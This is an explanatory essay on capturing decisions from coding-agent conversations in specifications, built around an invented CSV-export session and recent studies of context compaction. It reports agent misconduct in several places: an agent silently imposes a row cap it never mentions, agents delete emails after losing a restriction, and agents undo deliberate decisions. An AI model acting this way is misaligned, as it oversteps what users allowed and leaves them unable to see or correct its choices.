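# Capturing decisions made in conversation with a coding agent in a durable, reviewable specification

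## What it means to capture a decision from a conversation

A coding agent is a program that writes, changes and runs software based on a user's instructions in ordinary language. During their conversation, the user decides much of what the finished software has to do by approving proposals, adding limits and sometimes reversing earlier requests. Capturing a decision means recording one of these choices in writing outside the conversation, where colleagues and later agents can find it. These records usually go in a specification, or spec, which is a written statement of what the software must do and within what limits, so that someone can check the work against it.

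Software teams lost decisions in meetings and passing conversations long before they had agents, Baker notes in *How to Capture Intent when Coding with Agents*, an article from Tessl, which makes spec-writing tools. But a conversation with a coding agent may be the only place where anyone stated the decision, and only one person took part in it. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey at Microsoft in which 19.7% of the 223 developers who wrote substantive answers about design and planning wanted a system that recovers the context behind past decisions.

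### Agents, sessions and specifications

A coding agent is built around a large language model, a system trained to continue a text. The model can only produce text, so a surrounding program, the harness, gives it tools, which are functions that read a file, edit it or run a command. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool and feeds the result back, and the model continues from there. The programmer Simon Willison's short definition, in *What is agentic engineering?*, is that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Coding agents are agents that can both write and execute code, such as Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI.

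The model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness resends the entire conversation every time the user sends a new message, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. The context window is the limit on how much the model can take in at once, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Current windows hold from hundreds of thousands to over a million tokens, according to *Context Anchoring* (Garg, 2026), an essay by an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks. The conversation shares that space with the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands and its standing instructions.

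When the context window fills, the harness replaces older conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, warns in its glossary that this step may lose instructions a user gave only in conversation. OpenAI describes the same mechanism in *Prompting*, a guide to Codex.

A session is a continuous conversation between a user and a coding agent, including the agent's tool calls. OpenAI calls this a thread. Each turn in a session begins with a user's message and ends when the agent finishes responding. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that a new session starts with a fresh context window, without the history of earlier sessions. The agent can still read the project's files, including any standing instructions the team keeps there. But it has no access to what the user agreed to in an earlier session unless the user reopens that session or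 someone wrote the agreement down.

A specification is the natural place to write down a decision. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a testable requirement that users of a network tool receive query results within five seconds on networks of up to 500 devices. An instruction to "make queries fast" gives no limit to test against, and an agent that receives it may choose its own limit and carry on. For this reason, spec-driven tools such as GitHub Spec Kit have the agent work from a written specification.

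### Six kinds of decision in one invented session

A decision is a choice about what the software must do, how to build it or how the agent must work, which the user has settled by stating or approving it. It should be small enough for the user to understand its implications at a glance and concrete enough to turn into a check on the code, criteria taken from *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026). That paper's definition covers only the behaviour of a feature. The one used here is wider because users also settle which parts of a codebase an agent may change.

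In an invented example, a developer who maintains an online shop's administration pages starts a session by asking for a CSV export of orders (CSV is a plain-text table format that spreadsheets can open). Her request is a stated requirement. The agent replies that a large export might keep the browser waiting until the connection fails, and proposes a background job that prepares the file while she does something else. She types "fine", which makes the background job an approved proposal.

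Next she tells the agent to leave out cancelled orders, which is an added constraint. Later, after comparing a first export with the accounts, she makes a reversal: she wants cancelled orders included, but marked. She also tells the agent not to touch the billing module. This is a scope exclusion, which limits what the work may change but doesn't affect what the export does. While writing the job, the agent caps the file at 10,000 rows without asking her about the cap or mentioning it in its replies. The cap is a silent choice, meaning one the agent made in the code without the user stating or approving it.

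A silent choice belongs with the other five because anyone who captures the session has to deal with it, even though it is not strictly a decision until the user settles it. The developer may be happy with 10,000 rows, or her shop may have 40,000 orders, which could make the export useless to her.

The line between an approved proposal and a silent choice is less clear than the example suggests. Kasibatla and colleagues imagine a conference organiser who asks an agent to plan the access rules for a paper-reviewing site. The plan hides reviewers' names from authors but not authors' names from reviewers, and the organiser accepts it without noticing that there was a choice to make. This kind of approval is weak evidence of what he wants, and a record that gives it the same weight as an explicit instruction overstates it.

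### What the request, the code and the chat reveal

A colleague who wants to know what the developer decided about the export can look in three places.

| Item | Original request | Final code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV export of orders | The whole item | A working export | The request in the developer's words |
| Background job | Nothing | The job, with no sign of who wanted it | The agent's proposal and its reason, then "fine" |
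| Leave out cancelled orders | Nothing | Nothing, since later code replaced it | The instruction, with no mark to show that it has lapsed |
| Include cancelled orders, marked | Nothing | Cancelled orders with a mark | The new instruction, some way below the old one |
| Leave the billing module alone | Nothing | Nothing, since the module looks as it did before | The instruction |
| Cap of 10,000 rows | Nothing | The number | Nothing in the messages; the number appears only in the agent's edit |

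The request accounts for one of the six items. A reader can find traces of four in the code but cannot tell which of them anyone wanted. The row cap and the background job both appear as working code, although the developer approved one and never heard of the other. Claudino and colleagues make the general point that the developer's assumptions are difficult to tell from the agent's once the code exists.

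Rejected options are even harder to recover. In Garg's example, a program uses a queueing library directly. A reader can't tell from the code whether the team debated a wrapper and rejected it, or whether the agent generated the direct version first and nobody questioned it. Similarly, a reader couldn't discover the billing exclusion from the export code. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026), a paper on recovering specifications from coding sessions, uses the term "undiscoverable facts" for what an implementer cannot infer from a codebase, and the exclusion fits this description.

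The chat contains the most information of the three but is the hardest to use. A reply such as "Fine" is unclear without the message before it. A colleague who searches the conversation for "cancelled" may find the instruction to leave out cancelled orders and stop reading there.

### The six steps of capture

Capture takes six steps: recognise the decision, word it, confirm it, store it, supersede whatever it replaces, and check the result.

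People settle things in passing, so recognizing a decision takes some care. Whoever records the developer's "fine" has to go back to the agent's proposal to learn what she approved. If she had only wondered aloud whether the export could skip cancelled orders, she would not have decided anything. No message mentions the row cap, so finding it requires comparing the finished code with the conversation.

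Wording turns the decision into a statement that a reader can understand without the chat. Claudino and colleagues take three qualities from the international standard for requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148: a requirement should have one clear meaning, impose one obligation, and come with a way to check whether the software meets it. The developer's "Fine" becomes "The order export runs as a background job." Writing "All exports run as background jobs" would go further than she did. Her remark about billing is harder to word because it could apply only to this change, or it could mean that agents should never edit that module.

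The user decides that in the confirming step, when she sees the proposed wording and accepts, rejects or corrects it. The row cap goes to her as a question. She can still answer carelessly, but she is looking at one sentence rather than a long plan.

Storing means putting the entry in a file that other people can open, preferably under version control so that its edit history is kept. A team can keep a living specification, which it revises as the system changes so that it always describes the current intent. It can also keep change records, which each describe one change and are not revised once that change is complete. An architecture decision record (ADR) is a short dated file that records one design decision, its context and its consequences. Garg separates project-wide conventions, which rarely change, from decisions about a single feature, which may change in every session.

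Superseding an entry means marking it as replaced by a later one and linking the two. Keeping the line about leaving out cancelled orders is less tidy than deleting it, but it lets a colleague who later has the same idea see that the developer tried it and reversed the decision.

The last step is to check the record for coverage and fidelity. Coverage is the share of decisions still in force that the record contains. Four are in force when the invented session ends: the export, the background job, the marked cancelled orders and the billing exclusion. A spec that lists only the export and the background job therefore has a coverage of one half. The row cap does not count until the developer approves it. Fidelity is whether an entry matches what the user decided, with nothing added or altered. The rule about "all exports" would fail on fidelity even in a spec with full coverage.

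Suppose the developer has confirmed that the billing exclusion applies to this change only, and has not yet answered the question about the cap. The record could then look like this:

| Entry | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The administration pages offer a CSV export of orders. | Developer's opening request | Approved |
| The order export runs as a background job. | Agent's proposal; developer replied "fine" | Approved |
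| The export leaves out cancelled orders. | Developer's instruction | Superseded by the next entry |
| The export includes cancelled orders and marks them. | Developer's later instruction | Approved; replaces the entry above |
| This change must not modify the billing module. | Developer's instruction; scope confirmed | Approved |
| The export stops at 10,000 rows. | Agent's code; no statement by the developer | Open question |

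This takes time and isn't worthwhile for every session. Garg would keep no record for a quick question, a few bullet points for a feature that takes less than an hour, and a full document for work that takes several days or involves several developers.

### Durable and reviewable

A durable entry remains available after the session ends. Garg tests for this by asking whether the user could close the conversation now and start a new one without anxiety. A saved transcript passes part of the test, because Claude Code writes every message and tool result to a file. But by default that file is stored on the developer's own machine, and it records an instruction that no longer applies in the same way as the one that replaced it.

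An entry is reviewable only if someone who was not in the conversation can approve or dispute it. That person needs to know where the entry came from and whether it is proposed, approved, superseded or still open. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) treats an agent's notes and unaccepted designs as local working memory, which becomes fact for the organisation only after a proposal, acceptance by someone with the authority to give it, and a versioned commit. Authority is easy to overlook in a chat. In the paper's example, a change affects both orders and payments, which have separate owners, and it stays pending until both owners accept it. Our developer's "fine" was enough for the agent to proceed, but whether it binds her team depends on her role.

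An entry's source and status also help a reader work out why the text and the software disagree. Requirement drift is change in what the user wants as work proceeds, by addition, clarification or reversal, as with the cancelled orders. If nobody updates the spec afterwards, it no longer describes the intended behaviour, which is called spec decay. Implementation drift is the agent's departure from a spec that is still correct, for instance an export that includes cancelled orders without marking them. The fix for spec decay is to correct the text, and the fix for implementation drift is to correct the code. A reader who finds a mismatch with no source or date beside the entry has to guess which of the two to correct.

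The guess is most dangerous in specification-only review, where a person or an agent sees the specification and the work but not the conversation behind them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises that a separate reviewer start from the acceptance criteria and the work itself, because the context that wrote the code has already committed to a plan and would miss many of the same problems on a second look. But a reviewer who hasn't seen the conversation can learn what the developer decided only from the spec. If the spec still excludes cancelled orders after the developer has asked to include them, the reviewer will reject a correct export. If it doesn't say that the billing module is off limits, the reviewer has no reason to object when the agent edits it. The reviewer also can't tell whether the developer chose the 10,000-row cap or has never seen it.

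## How requirements change during a working session

The developer in the invented session reversed her instruction about cancelled orders after comparing a first export with the accounts. Judging by logs of real sessions, this is ordinary behaviour. People say part of what they want, look at what the agent produces and then say more. A written record therefore has to change with the requirements, and some changes are much harder to track than others.

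### Addition, clarification and reversal

An addition is a requirement nobody had stated before. For example, our developer might ask for a column showing refunds. A clarification makes an existing requirement more precise without contradicting it, as when she explains that "marked" means a separate column containing the word "cancelled". A reversal withdraws or replaces something she had already settled. It can be partial. Raising an agreed time limit from five seconds to ten keeps a limit in place but makes the old figure wrong.

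| Change | The spec if nobody updates it | Work for whoever keeps the record |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | True but incomplete | Write a new entry |
| Clarification | True but open to more than one reading | Reword an existing entry |
| Reversal | False in at least one entry | Find the old entry, work out how much of it still holds, mark it as superseded and write its replacement |

Reversal is the hardest of these to record because it makes an existing entry false. If nobody records it, the spec is wrong rather than just incomplete. An agent that reads the old entry at the start of the next session has no reason to doubt it and may change correct code back to the behaviour the user rejected.

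Just adding the new decision at the bottom of the file would leave two entries that contradict each other. Somebody has to find the old one, and the user's message may not help much. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who asked, "Can we convert back to cmdliner?" (cmdliner is a library for building command-line programs). The message is phrased as a question and doesn't mention why the project had stopped using the library. A reversal can also invalidate entries that the user never mentions. If our developer replaced the background job with a direct download, an entry about emailing her when the file is ready would no longer make sense.

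### Developers refine their requests as they go

The cmdliner message comes from a collection of 74,998 messages in 11,579 sessions. The 899 developers who wrote them had no assigned task or observer. They used Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding assistants that work inside a code editor. A tool called SpecStory saved their chats as text files, which the developers committed to public GitHub repositories.

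Tang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5 mini, label each message with one or more of 20 intentions. Developers asked for something that didn't yet exist in only 5.86% of the messages. They asked to adjust, constrain or refine existing code more than four times as often, in 24.84%. In 7.21%, they redirected an agent whose code ran but missed what they meant. Tang and colleagues use the term "progressive specification" for this pattern, in which developers revise partly finished work rather than describing the whole task at the start.

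Opening messages were about twice as long as later ones, averaging 1,003 characters against 499, and 15.89% of them asked for something new, compared with 4.03% of later messages. They were also somewhat more likely to set rules for the agent's behaviour, such as analysing the code without changing it. A spec based on the opening message alone would probably state the purpose of the work correctly but miss many of its details.

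Developers asked for adjustments for two different reasons, so the 24.84% is not the share of messages that changed a requirement. Sometimes the agent had departed from what they wanted, which is implementation drift. One developer, for example, asked why it wasn't following a preferences file. In other cases the goal or the surrounding system had changed. Another developer had added a field to the server side of a program and wanted the user interface to match. That is a new requirement, and an existing spec would need a new entry for it.

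Bug reports complicate the count further. Nearly a quarter of the messages reported a failure, and Tang and colleagues argue that some of these introduced constraints that nobody had stated. For example, "Table doesn't update until I refresh" reads like a complaint about broken code, but it also adds a requirement if nobody had asked for a table that updates by itself. Anyone who looks only for explicit instructions when capturing decisions will miss that requirement.

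Many of the messages, like our developer's "fine", were too short to understand on their own. About a third had 50 characters or fewer, and one of the paper's examples is "Nope, still gray."

The median session had three messages, and 58% of sessions had three or fewer. The researchers grouped the longer sessions by their sequence of intentions, and one group of 896 sessions had a median of 27 messages and mixed new work, debugging and checking. Requirements have the most opportunity to change in these sessions, and the early messages are the most likely to be compacted. Developers also tended to continue the same kind of work in the next session, which the researchers interpreted as a way of clearing the agent's context. A requirement can therefore keep changing after the conversation that introduced it ends.

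The model's labels are reasonably accurate. Its average F1 score was 0.802 on 400 messages that two researchers had labelled, where 1 would mean no missing or false labels. The sample of developers is a bigger limitation, because two thirds of the repositories had a single contributor and many were early-stage personal projects, where one person can change a requirement without asking anyone.

### Interruptions and pushback

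Tang's team left out agents that run in a terminal, such as Claude Code, because users of those tools tend to hand over larger tasks and let the agent plan the steps. SWE-chat, a dataset from Stanford University, consists mostly of such sessions. The developers whose sessions it contains had installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves each session's transcript to a separate branch of the repository and links it to the resulting commits. Researchers collect the transcripts from public repositories whose owners have turned on this logging and whose licences allow redistribution.

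The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts. It has over three times as many sessions as the first release in April, which covered 205 repositories. Claude Code's share of sessions has fallen from 85% to 68.8% as users of other agents have joined.

In the Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), users interrupted the agent while it was working in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Users therefore raised most of their objections without being asked, often after the agent had already written the code.

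The 50.2% pushback figure doesn't measure how often requirements change. Pushback includes corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work. Some corrections leave the requirements as they were, as when a user points out that the agent edited the wrong file, while others reverse an earlier decision, as in "actually, let's do X instead". The figure also leaves out some new requirements, because a message like "good, also add unit tests" counts as ordinary progress.

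A model also assigned the pushback labels. In a test on 100 prompts, it agreed with human annotators 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback, and 67% of the time when choosing the type.

The dataset's closest measure of reversal is a whole-session label, "mind changer", which Baumann and colleagues use for users whose overall goal or requirements shift partway through. Their example is someone who asks the agent to hide a command and later decides to remove it entirely. The label applied to 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, and to 8.0% of other sessions. These percentages probably understate how many sessions contain a reversal, because the labelling model had to choose the user's dominant pattern and was told not to give too much weight to a single incident. Our developer, who reversed one detail of an otherwise stable request, would probably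 not be labelled a mind changer.

In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was the tool call that ends planning and begins the work, although this call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. The researchers conclude that users often wait for the finished plan and then redirect the agent before it changes any code. The transcript may then be the only evidence of the rejected plan.

The people in SWE-chat are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The dataset also omits sessions in which the user abandoned everything the agent produced, because those sessions have no commit. It may therefore be missing some of the most drastic changes of mind.

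### Where the requirements of finished work came from

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than the message labels or pushback figures to showing which instructions still mattered when the work was done. It describes SessionFarmer, a system that turns recorded sessions into test tasks for coding agents. Each task lists the requirements still in force when the original work ended and cites the user messages that support each one. The 242 public tasks come from an earlier SWE-chat release with 5,851 sessions, and another 56 tasks come from a company's private repository.

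In 87.6% of the tasks, at least one requirement cites a message after the user's opening one. In one public task, for example, a developer asked the agent to think about how to improve the page that lists a website's posts. The agent found a fault in the page numbering and suggested several other improvements, and the developer replied "fix them all". The finished task has six requirements that weren't in the opening request, including working links on every tag and a translated message for an empty list.

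That developer didn't change his or her mind about anything, so the 87.6% includes approvals as well as new or altered requirements. It is also a share of tasks, not a rate of change per turn, so a task counts once whether it relies on one later message or twenty. The lists contain only requirements that survived, so the figure doesn't measure how many instructions users withdrew.

About 14% of tasks span more than one session, both in the public set (14.0%) and in the company's (14.3%). The 34 multi-session public tasks had 40 later sessions, 33 of which substantively changed the requirements. Lu and colleagues gave the later sessions 76 labels, since a session could do several things. The four groups below account for nearly 95% of the labels.

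| What the later session did | Share of labels | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Added new behaviour or outcomes | 36.8% | Addition |
| Modified or replaced an earlier requirement | 27.6% | Reversal |
| Clarified conditions or constraints | 18.4% | Clarification |
| Only implemented, confirmed or carried over a plan | 11.9% | None |

Reversals make up a third of the labels that describe a change. If this holds more widely, a team that starts its second session from a spec written during the first may well have to correct existing entries as well as add new ones. Later sessions also contributed code, and they tended to supply a larger share of it in tasks where they supplied a larger share of the requirements (rank correlation 0.69).

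The finding that later sessions bring new requirements is better supported than the breakdown by label. A second model checked nine of the 40 sessions and agreed that all nine contained additional requirement information, but it chose exactly the same set of labels for only four.

The way SessionFarmer selects tasks probably raises the 87.6%. It keeps only work that changed between 100 and 5,000 lines of code, excluding tests, and drops changes that affect only documentation, so a ten-line fix that needed one message would not appear. The public tasks also come from the same early adopters as the SWE-chat figures, and 46 of the 242 are from Entire's repository, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The company tasks come from a different setting, but 14.3% of 56 is only eight tasks.

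### How fast the record has to move

None of the three papers reports how many requirements change per turn or per hour, but the labels from Tang and colleagues can be used instead to roughly estimate how many messages a person would have to check. About 29% of messages either adjust existing code or redirect an agent that missed the point, counting messages with both labels once. That is just under two messages in an average session of 6.5, and about eight in a session of 27 if the proportion stays the same.

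Some of those messages repeat an earlier complaint, and others ask the agent to follow a rule already in the spec. This estimate also leaves out bug reports and feature requests, which can contain additions too. It counts places to look for a decision, so the number of entries that need to change could be higher or lower.

Changes can also come close together. The median Claude Code turn in SWE-chat lasted about 20 seconds, not counting the time the user spent reading and typing. A user can approve a proposal, look at the result and reverse the decision within a few minutes, before anyone has recorded the approval.

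## Where decisions made in chat are lost

A decision exists only in the conversation until someone writes it down, and during a long piece of work that conversation is replaced several times with something shorter. A decision about our developer's CSV export can be lost at each of the points below.

| Point of loss | What takes the conversation's place | What can go missing from the CSV session |
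|---|---|---|
| Compaction, during the session | A summary, and the files the agent can open again | The instruction not to touch the billing module |
| The start of the next session | The repository and any saved instructions or notes | Which parts of the export the developer asked for |
| The commit | The changed lines and a short message | The version without cancelled orders, and why she gave it up |
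| Hand-over to a colleague | The repository, without the transcript | The evidence that she never saw the 10,000-row cap |

### Compaction within a session

When Claude Code compacts a session, it summarises the conversation. According to Anthropic, it then reloads from disk the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, and up to five files the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. If our developer had put the rule about billing in CLAUDE.md, it would return word for word. Because she typed it into the chat instead, it survives only if the summary includes it.

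In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how often such instructions survive compaction in real work. They took 44 SWE-chat sessions that had compacted at least once and had Claude Sonnet 5 list the constraints each user had given before compaction, 269 in total. Each constraint had to be explicit, specific enough for the agent to follow or break, and still in force when compaction happened. The same model then read only the next summary and judged whether an agent working from that summary alone would still know about each constraint.

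The summaries dropped 19% of the constraints, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of instruction. They dropped about 6% of the feature requirements, the largest group with 96, compared with 35.9% of process instructions, such as a request to pause for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions. In our developer's session, "include cancelled orders, but marked" is a feature requirement and "don't touch billing" is a scope exclusion. At these rates, the summary would be about six times as likely to lose the billing rule as the one about cancelled orders.

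The exact percentages are less certain than the gap between them. The 35.9% loss for process instructions represents only 14 of 39 instructions. A second judge from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the first on 88.8% of the constraints but found a higher overall loss of 24.5%. Its results also reversed the order of process instructions and scope exclusions, but feature requirements still had the lowest loss by a wide margin.

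The 269 constraints also omit some user decisions, because the extracting model was instructed to skip the main request and anything that only the agent had stated. They would probably not include the background job, which the agent proposed and our developer approved with "fine". The study therefore doesn't show how well approved proposals are preserved.

Salle and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether the information also exists outside the summary. An agent that has lost a feature requirement can find the feature in the code it wrote. No file contains the instruction to stay out of the billing module, so the agent can't recover it if the summary omits it. This explains why losing an exclusion matters more, but it doesn't fully explain why the summary omits the exclusion, because the judge saw only the summary and gave no credit for files. They also suggest, but haven't directly tested,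 that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue, though incorrectly, without a prohibition.

They also tracked a fixed set of rules through repeated compaction. In ProgramBench, a benchmark for coding agents, the agent has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The opening message sets three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first summary, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. This happened even though the prompt for writing the summaries included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the one before it, so a rule missing from one will also be missing from later ones unless somebody repeats it.

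Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of the rise over time may come from the mix of runs. At the lowest compaction threshold, the two GPT models compacted three to six times as often as Opus, so they would account for most of the late summaries.

An agent can still comply with a rule that its summary has dropped. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. But the loss matters for capture even when the agent complies, because an agent that writes the spec at the end of a compacted session works from the summary unless it goes back to the saved transcript. If the summary has lost the billing exclusion, the spec will probably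 omit it too.

### Why another study found that only 17% survive

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much lower survival rate, with an average of only 17% of "side constraints" still present after compaction. Side constraints are instructions that limit how the agent may pursue a task without changing its goal. The team calls its test suite CONPACT, but Salle and colleagues cite it under an earlier name, COMPINT.

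Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies were set up. Salle and colleagues examined summaries that Claude Code produced for working developers. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints by hand. In their standard test, they attached one constraint to the opening message of a conversation of about 100,000 tokens and never repeated it. The rest of the conversation was filler, which in the chat version was about 128 separate conversations joined together. A working developer is more likely to state a rule during related work and to repeat it when it matters.

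The models also differed. Wang's team mostly tested open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b, and included two methods that shorten a conversation without a language model, which kept almost nothing. The one proprietary model in the comparison, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the constraints, depending on the condition. The mix of instructions matters too, because more than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, which summaries rarely lose, and CONPACT's categories have no equivalent group.

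These differences may not explain the whole gap. The team also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, using the records of coding agents that had worked on those issues. The constraints were real and the conversations were intact, yet no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Each record has one user message followed by well over 200 turns without the user, so it resembles a ProgramBench run more than our developer's session. The 81% is probably the better estimate for someone who works interactively with a commercial tool, although it comes from only 44 sessions.

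Both studies found that process instructions are especially likely to be lost. In CONPACT, they survived less often than any of the other four types of constraint. With one model and prompt, putting "This is an important constraint:" before the instruction raised the survival rate from 9.1% to only 22.0%. Constraints also survived more often in shorter conversations, with about 90% surviving at 10,000 tokens in one set of tests.

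Constraints are lost when one summary has to cover the whole conversation. Failure to recognise them doesn't seem to be the main problem, because a small model that read only the user's messages and kept a separate list recorded more than 90% of them.

Wang and colleagues also have clearer evidence that losing an instruction can do harm. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told to. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the restriction. Repeating the restriction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. A summary can also change a decision. In one session, it turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

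Neither study counted the reasons behind decisions. Garg has found in his own work that these reasons fade before the decisions do. In his example, the agent retains the choice of PostgreSQL, a relational database, but loses the reason the team preferred it to MongoDB, a document database, and proposes a data layout that would suit MongoDB better. Something similar could happen with the CSV export if the decision to use a background job survives without its reason, which was to avoid keeping the browser waiting. A later agent might then add a page that waits for the job to finish, so the export would still run in the background but the browser would be kept waiting again.

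Garg's complaint that developers can't see what compaction discards applies less to Claude Code, where users can tell the agent what to focus on in the summary. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises them to read the summary when the task is important. But an omission is hard to spot in a summary that otherwise reads well, and our developer would notice that her remark about billing was missing only if she remembered making it.

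### Between sessions

Garg sees developers keep conversations open long after they become unwieldy, because closing them would lose everything that exists only there. When our developer closes hers, the next session's agent works from the repository. The code there includes an export that runs in the background and marks cancelled orders, but her instruction to stay out of the billing module isn't recorded. If the work is unfinished, the agent that continues it may change that module.

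Claude Code carries some information between sessions by itself. The agent writes notes as it works, called "auto memory", which Anthropic says may include corrections, approaches the user has confirmed, and decisions that the agent can't derive from the code. The billing exclusion would qualify. But the agent chooses what to save, and it doesn't save something in every session. At the start of a session it loads only the beginning of an index, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and opens the detailed notes if it needs them.

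The user can read and edit these notes but doesn't have to approve them. They also stay on one machine, so our developer's agent might remember the billing rule next week, but a teammate's agent working on the same branch would never receive it.

### At the commit

A commit saves a set of changes to a project's history, along with a short message. The changes appear as a diff, a list of lines added and removed. Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, uses the term "Decision Shadow" for the constraints, rejected alternatives and reasons behind a choice, which a commit usually leaves out. Agents now write many commit messages, but Stetsenko argues that these typically just summarise the diff, which a reader can already see. The paper supports this claim with argument and examples but no measurements.

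In the paper's example, a program renews a user's expired login whenever a service returns any error code in the 400s. The developer chose this broad rule deliberately because the service returns inconsistent codes. The developer had also rejected longer-lived logins, which would have violated a security policy, and renewing logins on a timer, which could have caused conflicts between simultaneous operations. A diff would show only the rule and not this reasoning, so a reviewer might think the rule careless and restrict it to the one code that signals an expired login.

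How much of our developer's reversal the commit history records depends on when she commits. If she waits until the end, the history contains only an export that includes cancelled orders. If she also committed the first version, a colleague can see that the treatment of cancelled orders changed, but not the reason, which was that the first export didn't agree with the accounts.

### What leaves no trace in the code

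Once the agent has built a feature, the code also records the requirement, though perhaps incompletely. Someone who loses the original can recover much of it from what the software does. An instruction to leave something alone, such as the billing module, leaves no record in the code, because an agent that follows it doesn't change the module.

The same is true of options the user turned down. If our developer had rejected a direct download, an agent looking for improvements could treat the missing download as a gap and add it.

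The tianpan.co blog post *What You Deleted Is Invisible to Your Coding Agent* describes several ways that agents undo earlier decisions. An agent rewrites a small helper function that someone deleted because the team's chosen library already did the job. It brings back a date library that the team replaced six months earlier, or restores a test that a colleague removed because it failed at random. It may also simplify the code by removing a check that exists for one customer's unusual data. In each case, the agent makes a sensible guess from the code it can see. These examples are anecdotes, and the post doesn't count how often they occur.

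The project's history records deletions. According to the post, though, agents seldom check it unless asked, and a message such as "remove unused payment idempotency layer" records what was removed but not why.

A team could preserve some exclusions by writing a test that fails if the export uses the billing module, or by blocking the agent from editing that module's folder. But somebody would first have to recognise the exclusion as a decision worth preserving, which already amounts to capturing it. A permanent test would also be wrong for a limit that applies to only one change, as our developer's did.

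### At hand-over

When a colleague takes over the export, the conversation usually isn't passed on. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps transcripts on the developer's own machine for 30 days by default, though sessions from its desktop app normally have no age limit. The terminal, desktop, web and VS Code versions each keep their own list of sessions, so even the developer may have to remember which one she used. A colleague who downloads the repository gets none of these transcripts unless the team has arranged to save them with the code, as the SWE-chat developers did.

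The colleague's agent then starts with the same gaps as any new session, and Garg warns that it may propose something the first developer already rejected. She can answer questions from memory, but only about decisions she knew about. She can't explain the 10,000-row cap because she never saw it, and her agent's closing report may not have mentioned it.

Without the transcript, the colleague might reasonably assume the cap is a requirement and copy it into the spec. The next reader would then find an export limit in the spec that nobody had chosen.

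## Extracting decisions from a finished conversation

Extraction means going back to a session's transcript, while it still exists, and writing down what the developer decided. It covers the recognising and wording steps of capture, and either a person or a language model can do it. Nobody has to stop work to take notes, but whoever reads the transcript has only the text to work from, and the developer still has to confirm the result.

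### From transcript to checkable clauses

Extraction begins with choosing which sessions to read. Suppose our developer planned the CSV export in one session, built it in another the next day, and kept a third open to ask about a fault in the login page. The extractor should read both the planning and building sessions and leave out the third.

Next, the extractor finds the messages that settle something, usually instructions, approvals and refusals. In our example, these are the developer's opening request, her "fine", her two instructions about cancelled orders and her remark about the billing module. Most of the agent's messages settle nothing by themselves, but the extractor needs to keep them because her replies refer to them.

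The survey *Abstractive Meeting Summarization* (2022) illustrates the problem with an invented exchange about the colour of a removable cover. A designer suggests three fruit colours and black, two colleagues agree, and the manager ends with "OK. Let's go with that." The manager's line shows that the team has decided something but not what, and no other single line states the decision. Replies to a coding agent such as "fine" and "the second option" also depend on earlier messages. For "the second option", the extractor has to find the agent's list and take the second item from it. Agreement to a proposal with several parts is harder to interpret. If the agent had proposed a background job and an email when the file is ready, "fine" would probably cover both, but our developer might have read only the first sentence.

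The extractor then drops any decision the developer later withdrew. A safe way to find these is to read forward from each candidate decision to the end of the last session, looking for anything on the same subject. After the instruction to leave out cancelled orders, for example, the extractor finds a message in which the developer asks for them to be put back, with a mark. It removes the old instruction from the list of current decisions but should keep a note of it for the superseded entry.

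Each surviving decision becomes one clause that somebody could check against the software, with a citation to the messages that support it. The clause about the background job needs two citations, one to the agent's proposal and one to the reply "fine".

An extractor can follow this procedure and still get the CSV session wrong. The first error in the table could occur if the agent's closing message had also offered to add a date filter and she had never replied.

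| Error | What the extractor writes | What a reader finds by following the citation |
|---|---|---|
| A suggestion taken for a decision | "The export has a date filter." | The agent's offer, with no approval after it |
| A missed reversal | "The export leaves out cancelled orders." | A real instruction from the developer |
| A silent choice recorded as the user's | "The export stops at 10,000 rows." | The agent's edit, and no message from the developer |

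Citations make the date filter and the row cap easy to catch, because there is no message from the developer to cite for either. They don't help with the missed reversal. That clause cites a real instruction, so a reviewer who checks only the cited message, without reading the rest of the conversation, will approve it.

### Earlier work on meetings and team chat

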